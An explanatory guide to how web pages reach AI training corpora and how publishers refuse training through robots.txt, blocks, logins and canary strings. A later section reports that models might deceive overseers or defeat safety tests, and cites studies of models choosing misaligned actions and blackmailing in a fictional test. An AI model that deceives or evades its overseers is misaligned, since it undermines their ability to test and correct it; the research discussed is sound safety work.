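# Keeping web-published text and code out of AI training data

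## How published text and code reach a training corpus

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of existing text called a training corpus. A large part of that corpus consists of public web pages, which their authors mostly put online for people to read. Authors who want readers but don't want their work used for training can choose among several measures, from using a text file to ask automated visitors to stay away to requiring a password. A page can reach the corpus by more than one route, and each measure acts at some point along the way.

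### One blog post, step by step

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically and follows their links. When it finds the address of a personal blog post in a page it has fetched, it adds the address to a queue. The queue is far too long to finish, so the crawler's operator ranks it. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected and given away large copies of the web since 2008, ranks partly by harmonic centrality. A site's harmonic centrality is calculated by taking one divided by the number of links needed to reach it from each other site, then adding up the results. A blog close to the well-connected part of the web scores high, so the crawler is more likely to visit it.

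When the address comes up, the crawler sends the blog's server the same sort of request a browser would. The server returns the page's HTML, which includes the post and its menus, scripts, sidebar and footer. Common Crawl stores the whole response in a WARC (Web ARChive) file, which it describes as immutable once written. A refusal that the blogger posts next year therefore does not by itself affect this year's copy.

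Corpus builders process the copy in different ways, and commercial developers tend to treat their methods as trade secrets. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) is one of the fullest public accounts. It describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The team also released its code.

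The FineWeb pipeline first extracts the text from the HTML. Common Crawl provides a text version of each page, but the FineWeb team found too much menu and boilerplate text in it. They ran their own extraction program on the raw pages instead, and small models trained on the result scored better. A blogger's "do not train on this" notice in the page footer is the sort of text that good extraction removes.

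The team then dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or higher for English, and applied rules that remove repetitive or low-quality text. About 36 trillion tokens remained. None of these filters checks whether the author objected, so if an objection has any effect, it must be earlier, when the crawler fetches or skips the page.

The web contains many duplicates, so the next step is deduplication. FineWeb used a method called MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints agree in at least one group. If *s* is the fraction of the two documents' combined distinct sequences that appear in both, each fingerprint agrees with probability *s*, and the documents count as duplicates with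 probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This probability is about 5% when *s* is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75, and above 99.9% when it is 0.9. The program keeps one document at random from each cluster of duplicates.

This matters to anyone whose work has a mirror (a copy at another address). If both the blog and the mirror allow the crawler, either version may be kept. If only the mirror does, its version goes into the corpus. An essay that quotes three paragraphs of the post usually falls far below the threshold for duplicates, so it stays in the corpus as a separate document, with the quotation.

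Penedo and colleagues first tried deduplicating all 96 snapshots against one another. This removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest ones, and models trained on the remainder hardly improved. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better and left 20 trillion tokens before further filtering. However, a post that stayed online for years can then appear in the corpus many times, which makes a model more likely to memorise it.

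Finally, the developer mixes the web text with other material, commonly books, Wikipedia and research papers, and trains a model on the mixture. Deleting the post from the corpus after that affects only models trained later.

Filters tuned for prose discard much of the source code found on web pages. C4, a corpus that Google built from Common Crawl in 2019, left out every page containing a curly bracket, a character common in many programming languages but rare in ordinary English. AI developers can get cleaner code by copying whole repositories from hosting sites such as GitHub.

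### The routes in

The post in this example passed through Common Crawl, which releases a new crawl about once a month, free to download. A single visit from its crawler can supply training data to many models. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, fetched between 6 and 19 November. About 768 million of the addresses were new to the archive.

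Anyone may filter this material into a corpus, and many groups have. C4 was an early and influential example. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that its makers started with the April 2019 snapshot, which held 1.4 trillion tokens of English, and kept 156 billion, or about a ninth. According to Common Crawl, OpenAI drew more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3 from filtered Common Crawl data a year later. Common Crawl also cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on such data. The derived corpora overlap considerably. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues) examined C4 and two later corpora, RefinedWeb and Dolma, each built from a different set of snapshots. Almost two thirds of C4's 15.9 million web domains appeared in both of the others.

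Developers train closed models on the archive too. *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes a passage from The Atlantic in which Alex Reisner reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon have all trained on the archive, and that paywalled news articles reached AI companies through it.

The larger developers also run training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, whose declared purpose is to gather training material. Cloudflare (2025), a delivery network that sits between visitors and a site's own server and can block requests, points out that these crawlers work the same way technically as a search engine's crawler. The operators use the pages differently. Blocking Common Crawl's crawler does not block GPTBot, or vice versa.

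Google's main crawler, Googlebot, is harder to deal with because it is a mixed-use crawler, meaning that the same visit can serve both the search index and AI training. A site that blocks it drops out of Google Search, which *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, Cloudflare, July 2026) estimates sends about 88% of referral traffic. Google offers a control token, Google-Extended, which fetches nothing itself but which a publisher can list to tell Google not to train on what Googlebot collects. In September 2026, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* announced further controls for staying in search while disallowing training, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft.

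A developer can also obtain text collected by someone else's scraper. A scraper is any program that extracts content from web pages, whether or not it identifies itself. There are no public figures for how much training text commercial scraping firms supply, but there is better evidence about the pages that chatbots consult while answering. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites that showed each visiting scraper different invented details, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. The chatbots often repeated details shown only to search engines' scrapers. The experiment tested answers, not training, but it shows that a page can reach an AI company without a visit from that company's own crawler.

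Text and code can also reach a corpus through copies, because a mirror or an aggregator may not carry over the original publisher's opt-out. Copies are a substantial source. When Dodge and colleagues ranked the websites in C4 by amount of text, Google's patent site came first. It republishes documents from patent offices around the world, some in machine translation.

Sometimes a site's owner sells a licence to its content, and no crawler is involved. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. People who write on someone else's platform should check whether its terms of service allow it to license their posts, because a refusal aimed at crawlers does not affect such a transfer.

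User-triggered fetchers load a page in response to a chatbot user's request, to help answer that one request. The page's text also becomes part of the conversation, which may later be used for training, depending on the operator's policy and often on the user's settings.

### What the visits are for, and how many there are

A publisher may welcome crawling for one purpose and refuse it for another. Cloudflare (2026) now lets its customers set separate rules for search, for agents acting on a person's behalf and for training. It also publishes running statistics on the purposes that operators declare for their AI crawlers. TechnologyChecker retrieved the shares below on 1 October 2026 for its *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

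| Declared purpose | What the operator does with the page | Example | Share of AI crawler requests, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Adds it to the material for training a model | GPTBot, ClaudeBot | 47.6% |
| Mixed | Uses one crawler for several purposes | Googlebot | 38.9% |
| Search | Indexes it to answer later queries | OAI-SearchBot | 8.3% |
| User-triggered | Reads it to answer a request made just now | ChatGPT-User | 3.7% |
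| Undeclared | Unknown | | 1.6% |

These numbers are less precise than their decimals suggest. They cover only crawlers whose identity Cloudflare has verified, so they leave out scrapers posing as browsers. Cloudflare also relabelled the series twice between July and October. In July, Weiss and colleagues reported that training rose from 22% of requests in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. Under the October labels, training already made up 33% of requests in the second quarter of 2025, so the rise is much less steep. In both versions, training's share has grown and that of mixed-use crawling has fallen.

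Bots of every kind made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, according to Cloudflare. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports this figure and warns that there is no standard way to measure bot traffic. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, though other security firms also find that bots are in the majority.

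### What a server can observe

A server can base its rules only on the limited information in a request. Each request normally includes a user agent, a line of text that identifies the program sending it. GPTBot's includes the word "GPTBot", while a browser's gives the browser's name and version. A program can, however, send a false user agent. Seiden and colleagues found that many chatbots fetched pages with an ordinary browser's user agent, and that some rotated through several.

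The request also comes from an IP address, which is harder to fake because the server's reply has to reach it. The address belongs to a network, such as that of a data centre or a household internet provider. Well-behaved operators keep their crawlers on dedicated ranges of addresses. Where an operator publishes its ranges, a server can reject requests that claim to be from its crawler but come from other addresses. This check does not stop a scraper that never claims to be a crawler and uses a residential proxy, a service that routes requests through household connections so that they look like ordinary visits.

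A site can still look for signs of scraping in a visitor's behaviour. A person reads a few pages, with pauses, while a scraper may request thousands in an hour, in the order of the site's links, without loading the images. Software also differs in how it opens an encrypted connection, and this "TLS fingerprint" can reveal a scraping tool disguised as Chrome. A content delivery network such as Cloudflare has an advantage over a lone blogger with one server log, because it compares fingerprints across more than 57 million requests a second.

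Server logs don't show how a page is used after a crawler fetches it. A request from Googlebot looks the same whether the text ends up in a search result, a training corpus or both.

### Four kinds of measure, and the reasons for using them

Publishers usually ask crawlers not to collect their pages through robots.txt, a public file at the root of a site that lists which addresses named crawlers may fetch. Compliance is voluntary. These requests became much more common once developers gave their training crawlers names. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of text in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma from sites whose robots.txt fully excluded at least one AI-related crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024.

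A publisher can set the server or delivery network to block requests that appear to come from unwanted programs. This stops crawlers that would ignore a file asking them to stay away, but only those the server recognises. A login, a list of approved people or an encrypted file goes further and keeps out every visitor without the right credentials, including search engines.

An author can also mark the document itself with a canary string, a long and unique sequence of characters. Corpus builders can filter out any document that contains the string, and outsiders can later test whether a model has learned it. Filtering is voluntary, as is compliance with robots.txt, but the string stays in any full copy of the text, including copies on mirrors the author does not control.

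How far to go depends on what the publisher has to lose. Many publishers are concerned about copyright and payment. Search engines copy pages and send back readers, but AI companies send back far fewer. Cloudflare estimated that in June 2025 Google crawled about 14 pages for each visitor it referred, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. The true ratios could be lower, because visits from the companies' apps may go uncounted. Other publishers worry about the load that crawlers put on a small server, or that a chatbot might repeat personal details to strangers.

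Researchers also have reason to keep test answers out of training data, because a test loses its value once a model has trained on them. Dodge and colleagues searched the C4 corpus for the test sets of well-known language benchmarks. For sets in which the model must produce a text, such as a summary, between 2% and 25% of the correct outputs appeared in the corpus word for word. A similar problem could arise in research on how AI systems might deceive or evade the people overseeing them, because a published description of a safety test could end up in the training data of the models the test is meant to catch.

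## Deciding how much protection a publication needs

Before choosing a measure, a publisher has to decide which collectors to guard against and estimate how much harm a leak would do. A recipe blog and a set of exam questions need different levels of protection, because the measures that stop the most scrapers also turn away the most readers.

### Three kinds of collector

A compliant collector gives its crawler a name, reads the site's robots.txt file and obeys it, so a refusal written in that file is enough to keep the crawler out. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl behaved this way.

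A careless collector doesn't check whether publishers have refused, but doesn't try to hide either. It might be a student whose script never requests robots.txt, or a start-up that downloads a dataset without asking how its makers handled refusals. A server can often block the script, which may well send a scraping tool's default user agent, but it can't stop the start-up from using copies already in the dataset.

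A determined collector expects to be refused and works around it, for example by using a browser's user agent and a residential proxy. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) warns that few measures are designed to stop a well-funded scraper set on copying a site. Such a collector may have no particular interest in a personal blog, but a disguised scraper gathering pages in bulk can still copy it.

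### Preferences and secrets

In *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training*, Ben Millwood asked whether forums and research groups should keep models away from work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In the discussion that followed, Millwood distinguished between authors who would prefer that models not train on a text but can tolerate some failures, and authors with a secret that models must not see at all.

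Millwood concluded that a publisher who needs to keep text secret needs something that would keep out humans too, though a page that only logged-in users can see might do in practice. If the publisher would merely prefer to keep the text out of training data, an imperfect filter is better than none. Such a filter also takes little effort and is unobtrusive, so authors can apply it to far more text.

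An author who confuses the two aims can end up worse off than with no protection. Someone who ticks a "no training" box may feel safe enough to post material they would otherwise have kept private. If the box only adds a line to robots.txt, anyone whose crawler ignores that line can still collect the material.

### What each measure costs

| Measure | Collectors it can stop | Cost to readers | Search and archives | Upkeep |
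|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in robots.txt | Compliant | None | Unaffected if it names only training crawlers | Regular checks for new crawlers |
| Canary string | Corpus builders who filter for it | Almost none | Unaffected | Low |
| Block at the server or delivery network | Also careless ones, and some in disguise | Occasional false alarms | Depends on which crawlers the rules admit | Rules need updating |
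| Proof-of-work challenge or CAPTCHA | Also more of those in disguise | A delay or a puzzle | Lost unless the site exempts their crawlers | Exemptions need updating |
| Login | Most, except those that open an account | Many people won't register | Lost | Running accounts |
| Reader list or encrypted file | Nearly all, unless a reader leaks the text | Only approved people can read | Lost | Highest |

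Authors who would simply prefer to keep their work out of training data can start with robots.txt and a canary string, which barely affect readers. Anyone publishing material that must stay secret needs one of the measures in the last two rows of the table. Blocks and challenges suit publishers whose needs fall in between, including those whose servers are overloaded by crawler traffic.

Even the easiest way to refuse takes some work to maintain. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a 2024 meeting of AI companies, publishers and campaigners held by the Internet Architecture Board, a body concerned with the internet's long-term design. Participants complained that publishers must consult each AI company's instructions separately, then keep watching for new companies and changed policies. They also noted that text without a stated preference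 counts as available. That includes everything people wrote before they had heard of language models.

### Adding up the routes

A text can reach a corpus by several routes, so blocking one may change less than a publisher expects. If the routes are independent and lead to a corpus with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the chance that the text ends up in at least one corpus is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

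Suppose a post has a 30% chance of entering a corpus through Common Crawl, 20% through a developer's own crawler, 10% through a mirror, 5% through a commercial scraper and 2% through a licence that its hosting platform sells. The chance that it escapes all five is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 47%, so it has a 53% chance of ending up in some corpus. Closing the Common Crawl route lowers that chance to 33%, while closing the licence route lowers it only to 52%.

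These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a given page. The routes are probably not independent either, since a popular post attracts both crawlers and mirrors. With the same five numbers, the total could be as low as 30%, if the largest route also carried every post that the smaller ones did, or as high as 67%, if no post travelled by more than one route.

The arithmetic still helps set priorities. An author who would simply prefer to keep a text out of training data should close the most likely routes first and may stop there. If the text must stay secret, closing the three most likely routes in the example leaves a 7% chance of a leak, which is probably too high. A login works better because it blocks several routes at once.

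### Control, pay and traffic

Publishers who want payment or a say in how others use their work can refuse AI crawlers to strengthen their bargaining position. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers admitted OpenAI's crawlers following licensing agreements but refused the other popular AI crawlers.

Blocking AI crawlers may reduce a publisher's readership. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied 30 newspaper sites, 24 of which disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt at some point. It compared traffic at sites that had just blocked crawlers with traffic at sites that had not yet done so or never did. Traffic in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. In the six weeks after blocking, weekly visits were about 7% lower than the comparison predicted.

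The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%. Two other sources of traffic data gave similar figures, but their intervals included zero. One of these sources, the data company Comscore, records browsing by a panel of households, so the loss of bot traffic is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at 23% of monthly visits. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers cost news publishers 7% of traffic, study finds* (2026) attributes the change to a different measurement window and updated methods.

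Small publishers have less reason to worry about losing traffic. When Zhao and Berman extended the analysis to 500 news sites, the loss was concentrated in the 50 largest. For sites ranked 101 to 500, the estimated effect was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. Traffic data are less accurate for small sites, however.

It is also unclear whether refusing *training* reduced the visits. Zhao and Berman counted a newspaper as blocking if it refused any AI crawler, including user-triggered fetchers. They suspect that chatbots mentioned these newspapers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them. But editing robots.txt doesn't remove a newspaper's text from a model already trained on it. If chatbots did cause a drop within six weeks, a more plausible reason is that they could no longer fetch the newspapers' pages live. A publisher who refuses only training crawlers might therefore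 lose less than 7% of its visits, or none. The data also end in May 2024, when Google began putting AI-written summaries above its search results, so the effect could be different now.

### Costs to everyone else

Some publishers now refuse access to the Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages, because they fear AI companies will collect articles from it. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, report that the number of publishers doing so has kept rising since January, although no news publisher has confirmed to them that an AI company took its work this way. *Fighting AI training*, from heise online, puts the total in their sample at 382 sites in May, up by more than half in four months.

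Publishers that block the Wayback Machine may be seriously damaging the public record to close a minor route into AI training data. The Internet Archive's *FAQ publishers blocking the Wayback Machine* describes rate limits, filters and monitoring against bulk scraping, and warns that each day of blocking leaves holes in the public record. The Archive has an interest in the dispute, but the loss is real, because if nobody copies a local paper's website today, nobody can check later what it published.

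Researchers lose material as well. Zhao and Berman used the Wayback Machine to estimate how many pages newspapers publish, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used robots.txt files saved by Common Crawl to trace the spread of refusals. In *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, Tori Noble (2026) adds that journalists and watchdog groups use scrapers to find security flaws and investigate discrimination, but grants that publishers' anxieties are often understandable.

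Broad refusals may also favour the largest AI developers. Search Engine Journal reports that BuzzStream, a marketing software company, found that 75% of the leading American and British news sites it examined refused Common Crawl's crawler, while 46% refused Google-Extended, the control token for training Google's models. Large developers can run their own crawlers or buy licences, but university groups and start-ups are more likely to depend on Common Crawl's free copies.

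Opting out appears to have little effect on models' general knowledge. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) describes an experiment with models of 1.5 billion parameters, some trained only on sites that had not opted out by January 2025. The study found almost no loss of general knowledge, but excluding major publishers weakened the models in specialised fields such as biomedicine. A blogger who writes on a popular subject can therefore opt out without noticeably reducing what models know. Specialists give up more influence over models by opting out, and if enough of them do, chatbots may give worse answers to medical questions.

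### Who opts out, and what remains

If careful publishers refuse training more often than careless ones, the remaining training text could become less reliable. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this pattern in the robots.txt files of the million most-visited websites in August and September 2025. About 25% of the top thousand refused GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the whole million.

They then examined 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning and accuracy. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% refused GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. GPTBot was also refused by 58.0% of politically neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

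The ratings involve judgement, so a second test is useful. It scored about 15,000 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Among sites with a mixed audience, 18.5% refused GPTBot, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan sites on either side. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the two groups refused Common Crawl's crawler at nearly the same rate.

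Training data has changed in the direction we would expect from these refusals. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of text in FineWeb from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, and the share from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that refusals caused this, and partisan sites may have published more. Quality also improved on one measure, as the share of FineWeb that an automated scorer rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

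The contrast between reputable and misinformation sites may also be weaker when it comes to enforcing refusals. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that about 24.8% of reputable news sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to turn away a test visitor calling itself ClaudeBot.

*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models how such a skew could reinforce itself. In the model, AI answers divert the traffic that pays for good writing, the best publishers withdraw because they have other ways to earn money, and the shared corpus gets worse. The model is theoretical and doesn't establish that such a decline is under way. Developers could also correct a skewed corpus by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of sources.

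### Should alignment research stay out of training data?

Alignment researchers have an unusual reason to protect their publications, because they worry about what a model might do with the knowledge. Beren (2023) argues in *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* that an AI system could deceive its overseers only if it knew a good deal about its situation: that it was in training, how testing differs from real use, and what the overseers look for. Much of this information is on the web. Beren proposes that developers leave machine-learning papers and the main alignment forums out of training data, and guesses that this would remove about 80% of the relevant material.

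One objection to filtering out alignment research is that models can help with it only if they know the field. Beren suggests training a model without the research, testing whether the model is safe, and then teaching it the research. Another objection is that a very capable model could work out whatever the filter removed. Beren accepts that this may be true but thinks filtering takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway. Beren expects that dropping the forums, which make up a tiny part of a modern corpus, would barely reduce a model's ability, but is less sure about dropping the papers.

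In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different selections of text about AI, then asked each to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well reduced it to 9%.

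*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results from adding text. A model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test fell from 65% to 19% after further training on stories of admirable AI systems and documents about the values Anthropic intends its Claude models to have.

These results weaken the case for hiding everything written about AI. They also suggest that authors who describe well-behaved AI systems may do more good by letting models train on their text. The filter that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, far more than any author or forum could withdraw.

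However, the experiments measured how models tend to behave, so they don't resolve Beren's main concern, which is that a capable model could use its knowledge of a safety test to defeat it. Tice and colleagues themselves think filtering may still matter for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

The evidence that published research can spoil later tests is firmer. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), about 150,000 transcripts from one of the company's own safety experiments entered the model's pretraining data. The transcripts lacked the instructions explaining their fictional setting, and an early version of the model sometimes treated details of the fiction as real, including a chicken company supposedly involved in its training. Further training largely removed the problem, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the model's wider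 behaviour changed. But the company could no longer rely on evaluations related to that experiment for this model. It now adds canary strings to the transcripts it releases.

Researchers can therefore protect different parts of a project differently. The argument and findings lose little if a model reads them, and other people need them. Test questions and transcripts should carry at least a canary string. Beren would keep exact testing protocols even from models that developers trust to help with alignment research. That makes the protocols secrets in Millwood's sense, so they should not be on a public page.

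## Writing a robots.txt file that refuses training crawlers

Martijn Koster, a webmaster, came up with the idea of robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, as Illyes recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines followed it by informal agreement for more than 20 years before it became a proposed internet standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. Koster, Illyes and colleagues warn in the standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

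Koster proposed robots.txt to spare servers from overload. Refusing AI training is a newer use, which OpenAI says it pioneered. Small mistakes in the file can undo a refusal, because crawlers apply fixed rules to it regardless of what the publisher meant.

### How a crawler reads the file

The file consists of groups. A group begins with one or more `User-agent` lines, each giving the name of a crawler, and continues with `Disallow` and `Allow` lines, each giving the beginning of a path. A crawler that follows the standard goes through these steps before it fetches a page:

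1. It downloads `/robots.txt` from the page's host, or uses a saved copy that is normally no more than 24 hours old.
2. It looks for groups that give its name, ignoring capitals. If there are several, it combines their rules.
3. If no group gives its name, it uses the group marked `*`. If there is no such group either, it may fetch anything.
4. It compares the page's path with the rules in its group and follows the longest rule that matches. If an `Allow` and a `Disallow` of equal length both match, `Allow` wins. If nothing matches, it may fetch the page.

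The order of the rules makes no difference, because the longest matching rule applies. If a group contains `Disallow: /` and `Allow: /press/`, both match `/press/photo.html`, but `/press/` is longer, so the crawler may fetch the page.

Matching starts at the beginning of the path and is case-sensitive. `Disallow: /draft` therefore covers `/drafts/` and `/draft-2.html`, but not `/Drafts/` or `/blog/draft`. In a rule, `*` matches any sequence of characters and `$` marks the end of the path, so `Disallow: /*.pdf$` covers every path ending in `.pdf`.

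If a crawler requests robots.txt and the server returns an error in the 400s, such as 404 (not found) or 403 (forbidden), the crawler may fetch anything on the site, even pages the file disallows. If the error is in the 500s, meaning the server itself has failed, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. If the failure lasts a long time, such as 30 days, the crawler may start treating the file as missing and fetch anything.

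Publishers who run a firewall should make sure it lets crawlers read robots.txt. Anthropic warns that blocking its crawlers' IP addresses may not work as a lasting opt-out, because the crawlers then can't read the file. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, requested robots.txt from 600 start-ups' sites in October 2026. Seven sites returned a 401, 403 or 429 error, possibly from a firewall. Another 11 returned an ordinary web page instead, which permits everything because it contains no rules for crawlers.

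Each host needs its own robots.txt file. Rules at `www.example.com/robots.txt` don't cover `blog.example.com`, and Anthropic tells publishers to repeat a refusal on every subdomain. A publisher with many subdomains can redirect all their robots.txt addresses to one file. Crawlers should follow at least five consecutive redirects and apply the rules they find to the original host.

Anyone can open robots.txt, so it is a bad place to list secret addresses. A line such as `Disallow: /unpublished-novel/` would reveal the novel's location.

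### A file that refuses training but admits search

The file below refuses the main training crawlers and leaves search engines free to index everything except a folder of drafts.

```
# Search engines and everyone else
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

# Training crawlers and control tokens
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Meta-ExternalAgent
User-agent: Bytespider
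User-agent: Amazonbot
User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: Applebot-Extended
Disallow: /

# Shared training preference
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Lines that begin with `#` are comments. The `*` group applies to Googlebot, Bingbot and OpenAI's search crawler because the file doesn't name them. The eight names in the middle share one rule. Every path begins with a slash, so `Disallow: /` refuses the whole site. Without the slash, `Disallow:` refuses nothing. The last group uses a name that several AI companies agreed on in October 2026.

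The `*` group applies only to crawlers that have no group of their own, though people often assume it applies to all of them. To keep OpenAI's search crawler while refusing its training crawler, Search Engine World suggests a group for OAI-SearchBot that contains `Allow: /`. That is harmless in a file with no other rules. Added to the file above, it would let OAI-SearchBot fetch the drafts, because the crawler would no longer use the `*` group.

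The same mistake can open a whole site:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /

User-agent: ClaudeBot
Crawl-delay: 10
```

A publisher might refuse all crawlers in the general group of its robots.txt file, then add a group for ClaudeBot that contains only `Crawl-delay: 10`. This non-standard line, which Anthropic supports, asks the crawler to wait ten seconds between requests. Under the standard, a crawler with its own group ignores the general one, so ClaudeBot may fetch the entire site. The publisher can fix this by repeating in each named group every rule that should apply to that crawler.

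### The names to list

| Operator | Name | What it is | Purpose | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | Crawler | Training | July 2026 |
| | OAI-SearchBot | Crawler | Search in ChatGPT | July 2026 |
| | ChatGPT-User | User-triggered fetcher | Answering a user's request | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Crawler | Training | November 2026 |
| | Claude-SearchBot | Crawler | Search | November 2026 |
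| | Claude-User | User-triggered fetcher | Answering a user's request | November 2026 |
| Google | Googlebot | Crawler | Search and other uses | October 2026 |
| | Google-Extended | Control token | Gemini training and grounding | November 2026 |
| Apple | Applebot | Crawler | Search and other uses | October 2026 |
| | Applebot-Extended | Control token | Training | October 2026 |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | Crawler | Training | October 2026 |
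| | Meta-ExternalFetcher | User-triggered fetcher | Answering a user's request | October 2026 |
| Amazon | Amazonbot | Crawler | Several, possibly including training | October 2026 |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | Crawler | Public archive, much used for training | October 2026 |
| ByteDance | Bytespider | Crawler | Training | October 2026 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic rows follow those companies' own documentation. The roles of the Apple, Meta and Common Crawl names are less certain, because Mehri and colleagues took them from a community registry. ByteDance publishes no documentation for Bytespider. Refusing Amazonbot is a precaution. Mehri and colleagues leave it out of their group of training crawlers, but Amazon has said that it may train models on what the crawler collects.

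A control token never appears in a server's logs, because no program sends it. Googlebot fetches each page under its own name, and Google then applies the site's rule for Google-Extended. A publisher therefore can't use logs to check whether Google has followed that rule, and a firewall rule that blocks requests containing "Google-Extended" has no effect.

GPTBot is a real crawler, but its name also works partly like a control token. OpenAI says that if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, it may use a single crawl for both training and search. A page can therefore be used for training without GPTBot appearing in the site's log. A site tells OpenAI not to train on its content, whichever OpenAI crawler fetches it, by refusing GPTBot by name.

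The Google-Extended token covers both training and grounding, which means giving a model text from web pages while it composes an answer. If a site refuses the token, the Gemini app no longer uses the site's pages to support its answers. The site stays in Google Search, and Search Engine Journal quotes Google's statement that the token isn't a ranking signal. According to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, Google documents no way to refuse training and keep this grounding.

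Google also lets publishers keep their pages out of the AI features in its search results, through a setting in Search Console, its tool for site owners. Google states that this setting doesn't affect training, and it directs publishers who want to limit training to Google-Extended.

### One name for several companies

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a shared training preference in robots.txt, named `__usage_ai-training`. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had proposed it the same day to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. His proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, puts the name where a crawler's name would go, followed by the usual `Allow` and `Disallow` rules, so it needs no new kind of line. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training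 opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces Kelley's example, which refuses training on a whole site apart from its press kit.

The companies differ in when they will start and in how the new name interacts with their older controls.

| Company | When it starts | How it treats the shared preference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began on 30 October 2026, with the rollout continuing | A rule that names ClaudeBot takes priority |
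| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | A tag or header on a single page takes priority |
| Google | Early 2027 | As a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the file names Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | GPTBot rules stay in force, with no published rule for conflicts |

Under Kelley's scheme, the `*` group never matches the new name, `__usage_ai-training`, so a file without a group for that name states no preference about training, even if it refuses every crawler. The new group doesn't stop a crawler from fetching pages, because it concerns only what happens to them afterwards. Publishers therefore still need the older names, and OpenAI confirms in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it will continue to respect them.

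Under Google's reading, a publisher who uses the shared name to refuse training will also lose grounding in the Gemini app. Sasson suggests adding an explicit `Allow` for Google-Extended to keep grounding. But Google-Extended controls both uses together, so this would apparently permit training as well.

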